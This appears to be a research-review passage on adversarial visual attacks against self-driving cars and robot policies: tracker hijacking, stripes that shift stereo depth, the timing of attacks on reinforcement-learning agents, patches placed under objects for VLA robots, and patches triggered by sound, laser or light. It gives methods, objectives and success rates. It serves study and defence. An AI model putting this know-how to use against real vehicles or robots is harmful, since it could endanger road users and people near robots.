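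A printed patch can't carry out this attack, because the attack has to move the box first and then hide the car. Ma and colleagues used a 32-inch screen on the back of a car to play an ordinary advertisement, into which they inserted one frame of the pattern that moves the box and three frames of the pattern that hides the car. The attacker needs the detector's weights and the tracker's matching threshold, but no other knowledge of the tracker. In digital tests, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases on average across four detectors and four trackers, and took 2.8 frames. The team found that 87% of the leading open-source trackers on a common benchmark share the design that makes hijacking possible.

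In the physical test, a camera approached the car at constant speed along four paths, in three kinds of light and against six backgrounds, with five videos of each combination. The researchers ran the videos through Apollo's detector and tracker, and counted an attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real car to any existing track. The attack succeeded in 79% of cases overall, 87% on cloudy days, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. Move-in attacks succeeded 87% of the time and move-out attacks about 71%. These rates describe tracking failures and don't show that a vehicle braked or crashed.

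To test the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues fed the false movements they had measured into a simulated car controlled by Apollo. The paper's abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, but its detailed results give 72.1% and 82.9%, so the rate of emergency stops is uncertain by about 13 percentage points. Without the attack, the simulated car had no collisions or unnecessary stops.

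Move-out attacks generally worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car might not reach the vehicle ahead before the false track disappeared. Move-in attacks worked less well at high speeds, because the victim could pass the parked car before the false track had moved into the victim's lane.

### Stripes that shift distance

A stereo camera compares two images to measure distance and doesn't have to recognise an object, but patterns can mislead it too. If a point's position differs by $d$ pixels between the images, its distance is

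$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the gap between the two lenses. To find $d$, the software tries many shifts and picks the one with the lowest matching cost $C$, a measure of how different the two image patches look.

A repeating pattern makes several shifts look equally good. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for a point $x$, any whole number $n$ and a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels. Take a camera with $f = 700$ pixels and $B = 12$ cm. A surface 7 metres away has a true shift of 12 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well, and they correspond to 10.5 and 5.25 metres.

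Ambiguity alone may not cause an error, because the software can still choose the correct shift. In an example from *DepthVanish*, the software estimated the distance to a patch with a simple repeating pattern as 7.1 metres, when it was 7 metres away. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, could still finely control the estimated distance using simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They trace the weakness to the way cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. These steps can change the stripes slightly, which may explain why a wrong match can score better than the correct one. The result therefore depends on the pattern and camera as well as on repetition.

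They could make a ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, perceive an obstacle as up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The stripes aren't strictly an adversarial patch, since nobody optimised them against a model. An attacker therefore doesn't need a model's weights, and the same idea can work on systems with very different software.

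*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled facility. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a popular autonomous driving framework judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. Half a second of exposure triggered emergency braking. The evidence for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes from the CARLA driving simulator. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 5.6 metres in half a second.

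Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without any attacker. This gives manufacturers a reason to fix the problem even if they consider an attack unlikely. It could also make an attack hard to prove, because striped surfaces are common beside roads.

### The dispute over deployed cars

Researchers disagree about how much these results matter for cars already on the road, but much of the best evidence for both sides comes from Qi Alfred Chen's group at UC Irvine. Chen co-authored the 2019 hijacking paper, the stop-sign simulations, the commercial test and ControlLoc.

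One reason for concern is the low cost of an attack. Wang told UC Irvine that an attacker needs only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. Chen pointed to the number of vehicles in use, with Waymo's robotaxis providing more than 150,000 rides a week in early 2025 and millions of Teslas equipped with driver assistance. A new attack may also succeed where an old one failed. In the stop-sign simulations, knowing the braking distance and sampling sign sizes correctly raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% without any new kind of pattern. Commercial systems also have some of the features that attackers exploit. Ma and colleagues note that Tesla's software keeps a short-term memory of hidden objects, which resembles the tracking they attacked.

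The commercial test gives some reason for scepticism, since attacks that worked well on academic models often failed there. Ma and colleagues, who tested no commercial systems, write that such attacks generally have limited impact on them. Their attack needs the detector's weights, which manufacturers don't publish, and a car with a screen in the right position. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign could remove or cover it, so a patch, like a sticker on a lens, mainly suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

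Other sensors can block some attacks. ControlLoc still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated runs when Apollo combined camera and lidar data but used the camera as the main sensor. When lidar was the main sensor, the system often corrected the error, because lidar measures the actual position of the car ahead. Waymo's vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras, so Chen's two examples don't face the same risk. Lidar is much less useful against a false speed limit, because it measures shape and distance and can't normally read the number on a sign. A stored map of signs could help, although it would be wrong after roadworks or a change in the limit.

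Combining sensors doesn't always protect the car, either. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on the camera alone seriously weakened systems that merge camera and lidar data at an early stage. The protection depends on how much weight the system gives each sensor when they disagree.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tested attacks on cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and found that human drivers and basic safety functions such as automatic emergency braking play an important part in preventing harm. The attacks altered camera data inside the system, which gives an attacker more power than a printed patch would. A driver may also see a stop sign that the software misses. A robotaxi has no driver, and emergency braking can itself cause harm if a false obstacle triggers it when other vehicles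 are following.

On this evidence, unnecessary braking is a more plausible danger than an ignored stop sign. Sign memory makes it easier to plant a false sign than to hide a real one, ControlLoc made a parked car seem to pull out more reliably than it made a car ahead disappear, and stripes shown for half a second were enough to trigger braking. An attacker needs to fool the system only briefly to make a car brake, but must keep a sign hidden for much longer. The attack would still have to overcome any lidar or radar readings that show a clear road, and whether it causes a crash depends on the traffic behind.

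This account may not fit newer driving systems as well. Some developers are testing the use of vision-language models, which produce text from images or video, to interpret traffic scenes. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered driving videos so that changes between frames misled such models, with success rates of 46% to 97%. They edited the video files directly and counted an attack as successful when the model's description changed enough, so the test doesn't show how a printed pattern would affect a moving car.

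Researchers carried out all the attacks described here, in simulation, on recorded video, at test sites or in their own road trials. None was a confirmed malicious use of an adversarial patch on a public road. Such attacks could still have happened, because a sticker can be gone before anyone inspects the sign, and a pattern shown on a screen for a few frames may survive only in the car's own video.

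## When a pattern has to be seen to matter

In the stop-sign simulations, a pattern could hide a sign in most video frames without making the car drive past it. The share of misread frames is only one of three factors that decide whether a pattern does harm. For any one camera image, the chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{misled} \mid \text{seen}) \times P(\text{consequential} \mid \text{misled at that moment})$$

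The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the chance that the pattern is in the image. The second is the chance that the model then gives a wrong output, which many attack studies measure. The third is the chance that an error at that moment leads to a crash, a dropped object or a failed task before the machine can correct it.

### Why a high error rate means little by itself

Once a patch works well, an attacker gains more from better timing than from a better pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pattern appears in 10% of a camera's images and misleads the model in 90% of those, and that 5% of the resulting errors cause harm. The chance of harm per image is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.45%. A patch that always misled the model would raise this only to 0.5%, while timing that doubled the share of harmful errors would raise it to 0.9%.

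A small chance of error per image can still add up. Over 200 images, the chance of at least one error would be about 59% if the images were independent. But errors tend to occur in consecutive images, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Multiplying averages can also be misleading, because all three factors change from moment to moment. Wang and colleagues (2023) computed two versions of a stop-sign pattern for the detector YOLOv2 and tested them in simulation. The version meant to work over a wide range of distances hid the sign 52% of the time on average, but 99% of the time at 4 to 5 metres and never at 10 to 15 metres. A car at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, even braking hard, so the success at close range came too late to matter. The version meant for longer distances hid the sign only 7% of the time at 4 to 5 metres, but 68% at 10 to 15 metres and 81% at 15 to 20.

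The same gap appeared with printed signs. One older pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 41% of the time on average across all distances, but only 27% of the time in the range where a miss could cause a violation. The redesigned pattern raised these figures to 62% and 57%.

### A car passing a patch

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If a patch works from 25 metres away down to 8 metres, the car covers those 17 metres in about 1.2 seconds. At 20 images per second, the rate Wang and colleagues (2023) use in their analysis, the camera takes about 24 images in that time.

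Only some of the camera images that include the patch affect whether the car can stop in time. If the patch is on a stop sign at the stop line, and the car can brake at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop. The patch therefore has to keep the car from braking between 25 metres from the line, where the patch begins to work, and 16 metres. The car covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds, while its camera captures 13 images. If the car hasn't started to brake by 16 metres, it can't stop in time, whatever its camera captures in the remaining 11 images. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car would have to start braking 28 metres before the line. The patch would then begin to work only after the car had started to brake, and could do harm only by making it release the brakes.

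Hiding the sign in all 24 images can still be too brief for the attack to work, because a tracker that keeps a missing sign for 40 frames would not have dropped it by then.

### A robot that looks only now and then

A robot that carries out action chunks uses only some of its camera's images. If it performs 20 actions per second and carries out eight of them before the policy takes a new image, the policy takes one every 0.4 seconds. A pattern that appears for 0.1 seconds at a random moment then has a 0.1/0.4 chance, or about one in four, of being in an image the policy uses.

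Real policies differ in how often they use a new camera image. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes π0 as predicting 50 actions at a time and carrying out 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot. The following table still assumes 20 actions per second.

| Actions per look | Time between looks | Chance of catching a 0.1-second flash | Movement affected if caught |
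|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 100% | 0.1 s |
| 8 | 0.4 s | 25% | 0.4 s |
| 16 | 0.8 s | 12.5% | 0.8 s |
| 25 | 1.25 s | 8% | 1.25 s |

Multiplying the last two columns gives an average of 0.1 seconds of wrong movement in every row. When a robot looks less often, it moves wrongly less often but for longer each time, so the average stays the same. A robot can often correct a tenth of a second of wrong movement, but an arm that moves wrongly for 1.25 seconds could knock something over.

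How much repeating the flash helps the attacker depends on the timing. Three flashes at unrelated moments have a 58% chance of coinciding with at least one image. If the flashes come exactly 0.4 seconds apart, the robot that takes an image every 0.4 seconds captures either all of them or none. An attacker who knew when the policy takes its images would need only one flash. *Adaptive Action Chunking* proposes varying the length of a policy's chunks as it works to improve performance, which would also make the image times harder to predict.

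Designers choose the interval for reasons that have little to do with security. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains that long intervals make a robot slow to respond to new information, while short ones can make its movements jerky because successive chunks may not fit together. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out that short intervals also need more computing.

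Some newer designs can respond to new input partway through a chunk. The policy in *πR²* (2026) takes in new joint readings at every control step but updates its visual features separately and more slowly, so a brief flash would still have to coincide with a visual update. Another method, ACT, computes a new chunk at every step and combines the overlapping predictions. Almost any flash would appear in its input, but predictions from clean images just before and after would dilute the effect.

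### Choosing when to attack a game-playing agent

Researchers were already studying the best moment to attack in 2017, with agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards. Early attacks altered every image that the agent received. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead gave the attacker a budget:

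$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; R(s_1 + b_1\delta_1,\ \ldots,\ s_L + b_L\delta_L) \quad \text{with} \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_{t} b_t \leq \Gamma$$

Here $s_t$ is the image at step $t$, $\delta_t$ a small change to it, and $R$ the total reward the agent can expect over $L$ steps. The switch $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker alters that image and 0 otherwise, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of images the attacker may alter. With only 20 steps there are already more than a million ways to set the switches, and each altered image also changes what the agent sees later. Since an exact solution is out of reach, Lin and colleagues used a simple rule based on the agent's preferences:

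$$c(s_t) = \max_{a}\,\pi(s_t, a) - \min_{a}\,\pi(s_t, a)$$

In state $s_t$, the agent gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(s_t, a)$. The attacker strikes when $c$, the gap between the highest and lowest of these probabilities, reaches a chosen threshold. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent might give "up" a probability of 90% and "down" 3% when the ball is about to reach its paddle, a gap of 0.87. When the ball is far away, the probabilities might be 36% and 31%, a gap of 0.05. An error matters in the first case but not in the second, because the agent still has time to recover. To strike, the attacker alters the image so that the agent takes its least preferred action.

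Across five Atari games, Lin and colleagues' timed attack reduced the agents' rewards as much as altering every image did, though it altered only 25% of the images on average. They didn't compare it with altering a random quarter of the images, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of moments contributed.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared two ways of timing an attack on an agent playing Pong. The first altered images when the agent's value function, its estimate of its future reward, was high, because the agent is then close to scoring. This altered about 120 images per game. Altering every tenth image, about 125 per game, was much less effective, so the timing mattered.

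In another test, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it for the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. A pattern that stays in view can therefore work without precise timing, at least over ten frames of a simple game.

### Predicting the damage

An agent's preferences aren't always a good guide to danger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the preference-gap rule on an agent driving a simulated racing car. Most of its strikes came on a straight, where the agent was earning a lot of reward and strongly preferred its current action, but a mistake did little harm. The dangerous moments came later, near a corner. The rule needed about 80 strikes, a fifth of all steps, to match the effect of a single well-chosen one.

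Sun and colleagues found that single moment with their critical-point attack. The attacker first trains a model to predict how the car will move after each possible action. At every step, a program tries 200 wrong steering angles in this model and calculates the damage from each:

$$D = \left|\,T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})\,\right|$$

$T$ measures danger, which for the car is its distance from the centre of the road. The states $s'_{t+M}$ and $s_{t+M}$ are those predicted $M$ steps later with and without the attack, and $M$ was 3 in this test. The attacker attacks if $D$ exceeds a threshold. In one example, no steering angle was dangerous enough to trigger an attack at step 36, but one was at step 64. The method identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

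The method needed two strikes each in Pong and Breakout, another Atari game. Sun and colleagues compare this with the 25% of steps attacked in the earlier work. In their own tests, however, the preference-gap rule needed only six strikes in Pong and five in Breakout, so the improvement in these games is smaller than that comparison suggests.

The antagonist attack trains a second agent to choose when to strike and which wrong action to cause, so it doesn't need a hand-designed measure of danger. The second agent earns reward whenever the victim loses reward. The attack needed three strikes in each Atari game and one to five in each of four simulated robot tasks.

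| Rule | When it strikes | What the attacker needs | Images or steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap (Lin and colleagues) | The agent strongly prefers one action | The agent's action probabilities at every step | About 25% |
| Value function (Kos and Song) | The agent expects a high reward | The agent's value estimate at every step | About 120 per game |
| Critical point (Sun and colleagues) | A prediction shows serious damage | The policy, a prediction model and a measure of danger | 1 or 2 |
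| Antagonist (Sun and colleagues) | A trained second agent chooses to | Many practice runs against the victim | 1 to 5 |

Later attackers also learn when to strike. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an attacker for changing the victim's actions and lowering its score, and penalise it for striking often. They note that some earlier attacks aimed at stealth reversed the preference-gap rule and struck only when the agent valued its options almost equally. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses full access to the victim's model to select vulnerable states. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that predict how their surroundings will change, includes a simpler test that alters every $n$-th image, to represent an attacker who can't reach them all.

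An attacker doesn't always gain by waiting for the right moment. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an attacker learned to jam a controller's signals for as short a time as possible. In two simulated balancing tasks, it struck at the first step of every run. To cause a crash in 95% of runs, it needed 34 steps of jamming in one task and 35 in the other, while continuous jamming from the start needed 30 in both. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned attacker needed 31 steps and continuous jamming needed more than 80, but the saving came from how it spread the jamming over time, not from waiting until the quadrotor was more vulnerable. Jamming is different from showing a patch, but the balancing tasks suggest that an attacker generally has little reason to wait when a machine could fall at any moment. There is more reason to wait when the target is a car approaching a junction, because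 the car is in much more danger at some moments than at others.

### Why a printed pattern can't follow these rules

The rules based on preferences or value need numbers from inside the agent at every step. The critical-point attack needs the current state and a copy of the policy to predict what will happen next. An attacker who has put a printed patch on a wall has none of this while the robot is working, and couldn't act on it anyway because the patch stays where it is.

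The strikes are also too short for a printed patch to deliver. According to Sun and colleagues, one step in the simulated robot tasks lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five steps take only 20 milliseconds, while a camera recording 30 images per second takes one every 33 milliseconds. Their racing agent read its speed and position directly from sensors instead of using a camera, and the attack altered those readings.

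In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) add that many of these attacks are impractical even for someone with access to the image data. Some cannot compute a perturbation before the agent receives its next image. Others test several altered versions of the same moment on the agent, which is possible in a game that the attacker can reset but not on a road. An agent may also combine several recent images, and it will have stored clean copies of the earlier ones by the time the attacker finishes computing. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) also report that policies with a memory of earlier images are less sensitive to a change in a single one.

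Tekgul and Marchal solve this by doing the calculation in advance. They record one game, keep only the moments when the agent strongly prefers one action, and compute a single perturbation that changes its action in as many of them as possible. During the attack, adding this perturbation to an image takes about 0.03 milliseconds. In three Atari games, it reduced the agents' performance by up to 100%. The attacker uses the timing rule only to choose the training images, then leaves the perturbation on all the time.

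A printed patch can use the same idea. Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with the redesigned stop-sign patterns, which they optimised only for the distances at which a miss could cause a violation. The attacker still needs to know in advance which views will matter, and usually needs the model's weights to compute the pattern. Tekgul and Marchal tested a software-only perturbation that covered the whole image, not a printed patch.

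In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) placed a rectangle with a fixed pattern beside the track in a simple racing game viewed from above. The attacker chose where the car should end up after 25 steps. A program predicted the car's path and adjusted the pattern to bring every view in that period as close as possible to the chosen final view. In three scenarios the car reached the chosen place, though not always facing the right way. Random patterns had little effect.

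Each steering error changed the car's next view, and with it the pattern's effect, so a fixed object could cause a whole sequence of actions. The attack was easier in the test than it would be on a road, because the attacker had the policy's weights, knew the car's starting position and kept the pattern in view throughout. Moving the pattern partly out of view weakened the attack. Buddareddygari and colleagues also found that the best window length depended on the chosen destination, so the attacker had to tune the two together.

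### A patch made from the start of a task

An attacker may not know the whole task in advance. Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one who sees only its first $K$ steps. The attacker computes a patch from those steps, and the patch then appears in every later image without changing:

$$\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } K:\ \text{observe and compute } p \qquad\qquad \text{steps } K+1 \text{ to } T:\ \hat{a}_t = f(x_t \oplus p,\ l)$$

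The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the patch $p$ into the image $x_t$, $l$ is the instruction, and $\hat{a}_t$ is the resulting action. The patch activates at step $K+1$, partway through the task.

The method first places the patch on the small square of the attacker's most recent image where the model's attention weights for the words of the instruction are highest. It then optimises the patch's colours to shift the model's attention away from the objects that the instruction names and to push the arm in a direction that would bend its path sharply. To find that direction, a program tries 100 options and picks the one that would bend the path most.

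The following table gives the share of simulated OpenVLA trials that failed, for each of the four LIBERO suites.

| Steps observed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% | 58.7% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% | 81.0% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 80.7% |

Seeing more of the task helps the attacker at first, but waiting leaves less of the task to disrupt. The gain had stopped by 40 steps in every suite except Long, which has the longest tasks. The attack worked about as well on Hume, a VLA with a different design. Hume's average failure rate was 60% after 10 observed steps and 84% after 30.

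These figures include trials that would have failed without a patch, which casts doubt on the paper's comparison with older attacks. One of those attacks reportedly made only 12% of Long tasks fail after 10 observed steps, but Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the same family of models fails about 46% of Long tasks with no attack.

Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured delay. A failed trial scores 100%, and a successful trial scores the percentage of its spare time that the attack used up. In the Spatial suite after 10 observed steps, the average score was 67.6%, although only 33.4% of trials failed. The patch must therefore have slowed the successful trials too, using up about half of their spare time on average.

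In most trials of the Long suite, the first image after the patch was activated was enough to change the direction of the arm's next movement by 30° to 60°.

On a real robot, the attacker would also run out of time. Computing a patch from 30 observed steps took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 6 to 13 minutes for an older method that used the complete task. A simulator can pause during the computation, but a real arm keeps moving. At an assumed five steps per second, it would reach the 220-step limit for a Spatial task in 44 seconds, before the patch was ready to print. The method is more realistic for repetitive work, where an attacker could film the start of one run and put up the patch for a later one.

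The attacker also needs access to the model's attention weights and other internal information, so the method doesn't work on a policy that the attacker can only watch. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Placement in place of a timer

If a robot handles objects in a known order, an attacker can choose the stage at which a patch does harm by choosing where to put it. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who took six LIBERO tasks with two objects to move and shifted the same 25 cm patch from under the first object to under the second, without recomputing it. They ran 60 trials with each of five policies. Only 10 of the 300 trials succeeded with one version of the patch, and seven with the other.

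In the failures counted earlier, the arm usually dealt with the first object before it failed. Liu and colleagues didn't test why the effect came so late.

One plausible reason is that the patch looks larger to the wrist camera as the gripper approaches the second object. Halving the distance makes the patch under the object cover four times as much of the image. The arm also has to move most precisely just before it grasps something, so an error then is more likely to spoil the task.

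Any unfamiliar square under an object may cause some of this effect. In the test with the first object, the five policies completed an average of 92% of Long tasks with no patch, 61% with a random pattern under the object and 11% with one of the optimised patches there. Liu and colleagues report no random pattern for the second object, but they did test four patches made with other methods under it, and these left average success rates between 11% and 47%. The pattern itself must therefore have caused much of the drop, because the patches would all have lowered success equally if they had only been obstructions.

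The researchers also don't report the matching count for the first position, which is how often a patch under the first object makes the arm fail at that object and not later. Without that count, they have not fully shown that placement controls timing.

Placement also controlled the timing of failure less precisely on some policies than on others. With one version of the patch, the arm had finished with the first object in all 59 failed trials of Cosmos Policy, but in only 38 of 60 for π0, which failed before completing the first part of its task in the other 22. π0 was also more sensitive to the patch in other places, which makes placement a less reliable way to control when it fails. With the patch in the centre of the table, away from the objects, π0 completed only 50% of tasks, while the other four policies completed between 75% and 80%.

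Even with a suitable policy, the attacker can choose the stage of the task at which the robot fails, but not the exact time. If the robot handles the objects in a different order, the failure comes at a different time. A fixed patch also cannot be timed to an unplanned event, such as a person reaching into the workspace. For that, the attacker would need a way to switch the pattern on.

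## Ways to switch a pattern on at a chosen moment

A printed patch that is always active gives the attacker little control over whom it affects or when. On a road, it may mislead cars the attacker isn't targeting and, like a pattern on the lens, it can cause many harmless errors that reveal its presence. Researchers have therefore designed patches that stay harmless until a sound, a light or a nearby object activates them. Other attacks use no patch and disturb the camera itself at the chosen moment.

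The simplest method is for a person to move the pattern into the camera's view by hand. Han and colleagues stopped and restarted a robot arm by carrying a printed patch in and out of its view. An object without a pattern can also work. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The protesters didn't need to know anything about the cars' software, but they had to walk up to each car in full view of its cameras and of anyone in the street.

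### One print with two effects

A triggered patch has to mislead the model when the trigger is present and leave its output unchanged when it is absent. The objective therefore has two parts:

$$p^{\star} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[ L\big(f(\tau(A(p,x,t))),\, y_{\text{attack}}\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f(A(p,x,t)),\, y_{\text{normal}}\big) \Big]$$

As before, $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into an image $x$ from a view $t$, and $f$ is the model. The symbol $\tau$ is the trigger's effect on the image, such as blurring. The first term is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen output with the trigger, and the second is small when it gives the normal output without it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts, and setting it to zero gives an always-active patch.

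Suppose one pattern scores 0.1 on the first part and 2.0 on the second, while another scores 0.4 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 2.1 and 0.7, so the program selects the second pattern, although it is slightly weaker when active. A pattern can score well on both parts because the trigger changes the pixels that reach the model. The model receives a different picture when the trigger is on, and the program can adjust thousands of colour values until each picture gives the required result.

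### Sound that blurs the image

Many cameras have a stabiliser that corrects for shaking, using a motion sensor to measure how the camera moves. Certain sounds make the tiny moving parts of the sensor vibrate, so it registers movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser then compensates for this false movement, which blurs the image.

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used this blur as a trigger. Driving also blurs images, so their second part covers sharp images and images blurred in other directions and at other strengths. They added a term that makes the patch resemble a chosen picture, such as a cartoon character, to make drivers less suspicious.

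With patches pasted into driving images, both conditions held in 88% of attempts to hide an object from a detector and 92% of attempts to make it detect one that wasn't there. On one image classifier, success depended heavily on the false label. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time for "traffic light" and almost never for "trolleybus".

For the outdoor tests, Zhu and colleagues mounted a phone on a small autonomous vehicle, with the sound source beside it, and drove towards printed patches on closed roads at 5 km/h. They later ran the detectors on the recorded video. In the 150 consecutive frames where the attack worked best, about five seconds, the detectors missed a patched stop sign in every frame and reported a non-existent one in 86%. The same kind of blur hid a stop sign without a patch in only 3.3% of frames, so the patch was responsible for nearly all of the missed detections.

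False activation was rare. Simulated blur from driving at 40 to 60 km/h never activated the patch. In road tests at up to 15 km/h, the average false activation rate was 0.6% for hiding attacks and 1.1% for creating attacks. On different road surfaces, the rates were 0.2% and 2.2% respectively. At these rates, a car that took 150 images of the patch would misread about three at most, and a tracker would normally discard such brief errors.

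The main weakness is short range. With the sound source at the roadside, the hiding attack worked in all of the best 50 frames at up to 6 metres, but in only 70% at 7 metres. The success rate for creating a false sign fell from 98% at 5 metres to 48% at 7 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h stays within 6 metres of a roadside source for less than a second. The attacker also needs to know the camera model, because different motion sensors respond to different sounds. A camera without stabilisation would not respond in this way.

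### Laser light that draws a stripe

Most digital cameras read their sensor row by row, a method called a rolling shutter. If a light shines for a tenth of the time that this takes, it brightens only some of the rows and leaves a stripe across the image. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *L-HAWK*, presented in 2025, shone a laser into the camera so that a coloured stripe covered the patch. (They are not the team that put patches under objects for robot arms.)

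The stripe's brightness changes with distance, angle and daylight, and the lens scatters the light irregularly. The program therefore alternates between improving the patch and looking for the stripe that works best with it, using stripes recorded by a real camera. In digital tests, this method had a success rate of 94%, compared with 15% for TPatch's way of computing patches.

Liu and colleagues report a 91.9% success rate at 50 metres, compared with 59% at 7 metres for TPatch. The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car, which was moving at 5 km/h and was never more than 15 metres from the patch. The 91.9% is the average for two attacks, hiding a stop sign (100%) and creating a false object (83%). Each attack's rate is the share of successful frames in its best 50 consecutive frames, which is less than two seconds of video.

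TPatch's 59% is the average of its two results at 7 metres, where the sound had already faded. At 5 metres it scored 100% and 98%. L-HAWK therefore has a much longer range, but not a stronger effect at distances where both work. Over the best 150 frames, L-HAWK created the false object in 44% of frames on average. TPatch's rate was 86%, although its sound source was on the vehicle.

The camera must also be close enough to the patch to read it, however far the laser reaches. In a test with a parked vehicle, the attack had almost no effect when the patch was more than 12 metres from the camera, because the 60 cm print filled too few pixels at that distance.

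The attacks succeeded less often at higher speeds. Between 15 metres and 1 metre from the patch, the hiding attack succeeded in all frames at 10 km/h and 84% at 50 km/h, while the creating attack fell from 85% to 52%. The researchers aimed the laser by hand and attribute the drop to poor aim. In a separate aiming test, the laser reached the lens 99% of the time at 5 km/h but 65% at 20 km/h. The hiding attack still succeeded in every frame at 20 km/h, so either the aim was better in the hiding test or the sign sometimes disappeared without the laser.

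The laser itself may also contribute to the high success rate for hiding. Liu and colleagues point out that green light weakens the red of a stop sign. Their main results don't include a test of the laser on a sign without a patch, the comparison that made the evidence for TPatch convincing.

Without the laser, the patches behaved as intended in 99% of frames in the driving tests. That figure also comes from the best stretch of each video, so it would not reflect a brief false activation elsewhere. Software for detecting adversarial patches flagged at most 5% of the inactive patches and at least 99% of the active ones. An inactive patch could therefore pass an automatic inspection, but a car that ran such a check fast enough could detect the patch during an attack.

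Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a small robot programmed to halt at stop signs, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. This shows that the error can affect a machine's decisions, although halting at a sign is much simpler than driving. As a defence, they suggest reading the sensor's rows in random order, which would scatter the stripe across the image, or starting each image at a random row, which would move the stripe away from the patch.

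### Coloured light or an object beside the patch

In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted triggers that work without knowledge of the victim's camera. One is to shine coloured light on the patch, which changes the colours the camera records. With their patch, the detector recognises a stop sign in ordinary light, misses it under one colour and labels it "traffic light" under another.

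The other trigger is an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, placed beside the patched sign. A detector's output for one part of an image also depends on the surrounding pixels, so the cone can change the result without touching the patch. It can activate the patch, deactivate it or make it cause a different error.

Each extra effect adds a term to the objective, so fewer patterns satisfy every term. In digital tests on three detectors, a cone that activated an otherwise harmless patch worked in 70% to 88% of cases, while a cone that switched a patch from causing one error to causing another worked in 42% to 55%.

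The coloured light was much less reliable outdoors. In software, the patch met all three conditions (harmless without light, object hidden under one colour and mislabelled under the other) in 72% to 86% of cases, compared with 37% to 49% when the patch was printed and lit with a real light. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the real light differed in colour from the simulated one and that its brightness was hard to control. Without the light, detection accuracy was only 84% to 94%, so some errors happened when the attacker didn't want them.

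The cone had to be very close to the sign. With the cone up to 5 cm away, the detectors missed the sign in 90% to 96% of frames. At 15 to 20 cm this fell to 44% to 52%, and beyond 30 cm the cone had almost no effect. A cone standing on the road under a full-height stop sign would probably be too far away. The camera also had to be near. At 8 to 10 metres the attack worked about half the time, and even without the cone one detector recognised the sign in only 70% of frames.

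The following table compares outdoor and digital results. SwitchPatch's row is for coloured light, with each effect counted separately. "False result" means a non-existent object for the first two patches and a wrong label for SwitchPatch.

| Patch | Digital images | Outdoors, camera still | Outdoors, camera moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPatch | Hiding 88%, false result 92% | Not reported | Hiding 100%, false result 86% (best 150 frames, 5 km/h) |
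| L-HAWK | Hiding 95%, false result 95% | Hiding 99.8%, false result 88% (best 150 frames) | Hiding 100%, false result 83% (best 50 frames, 5 km/h) |
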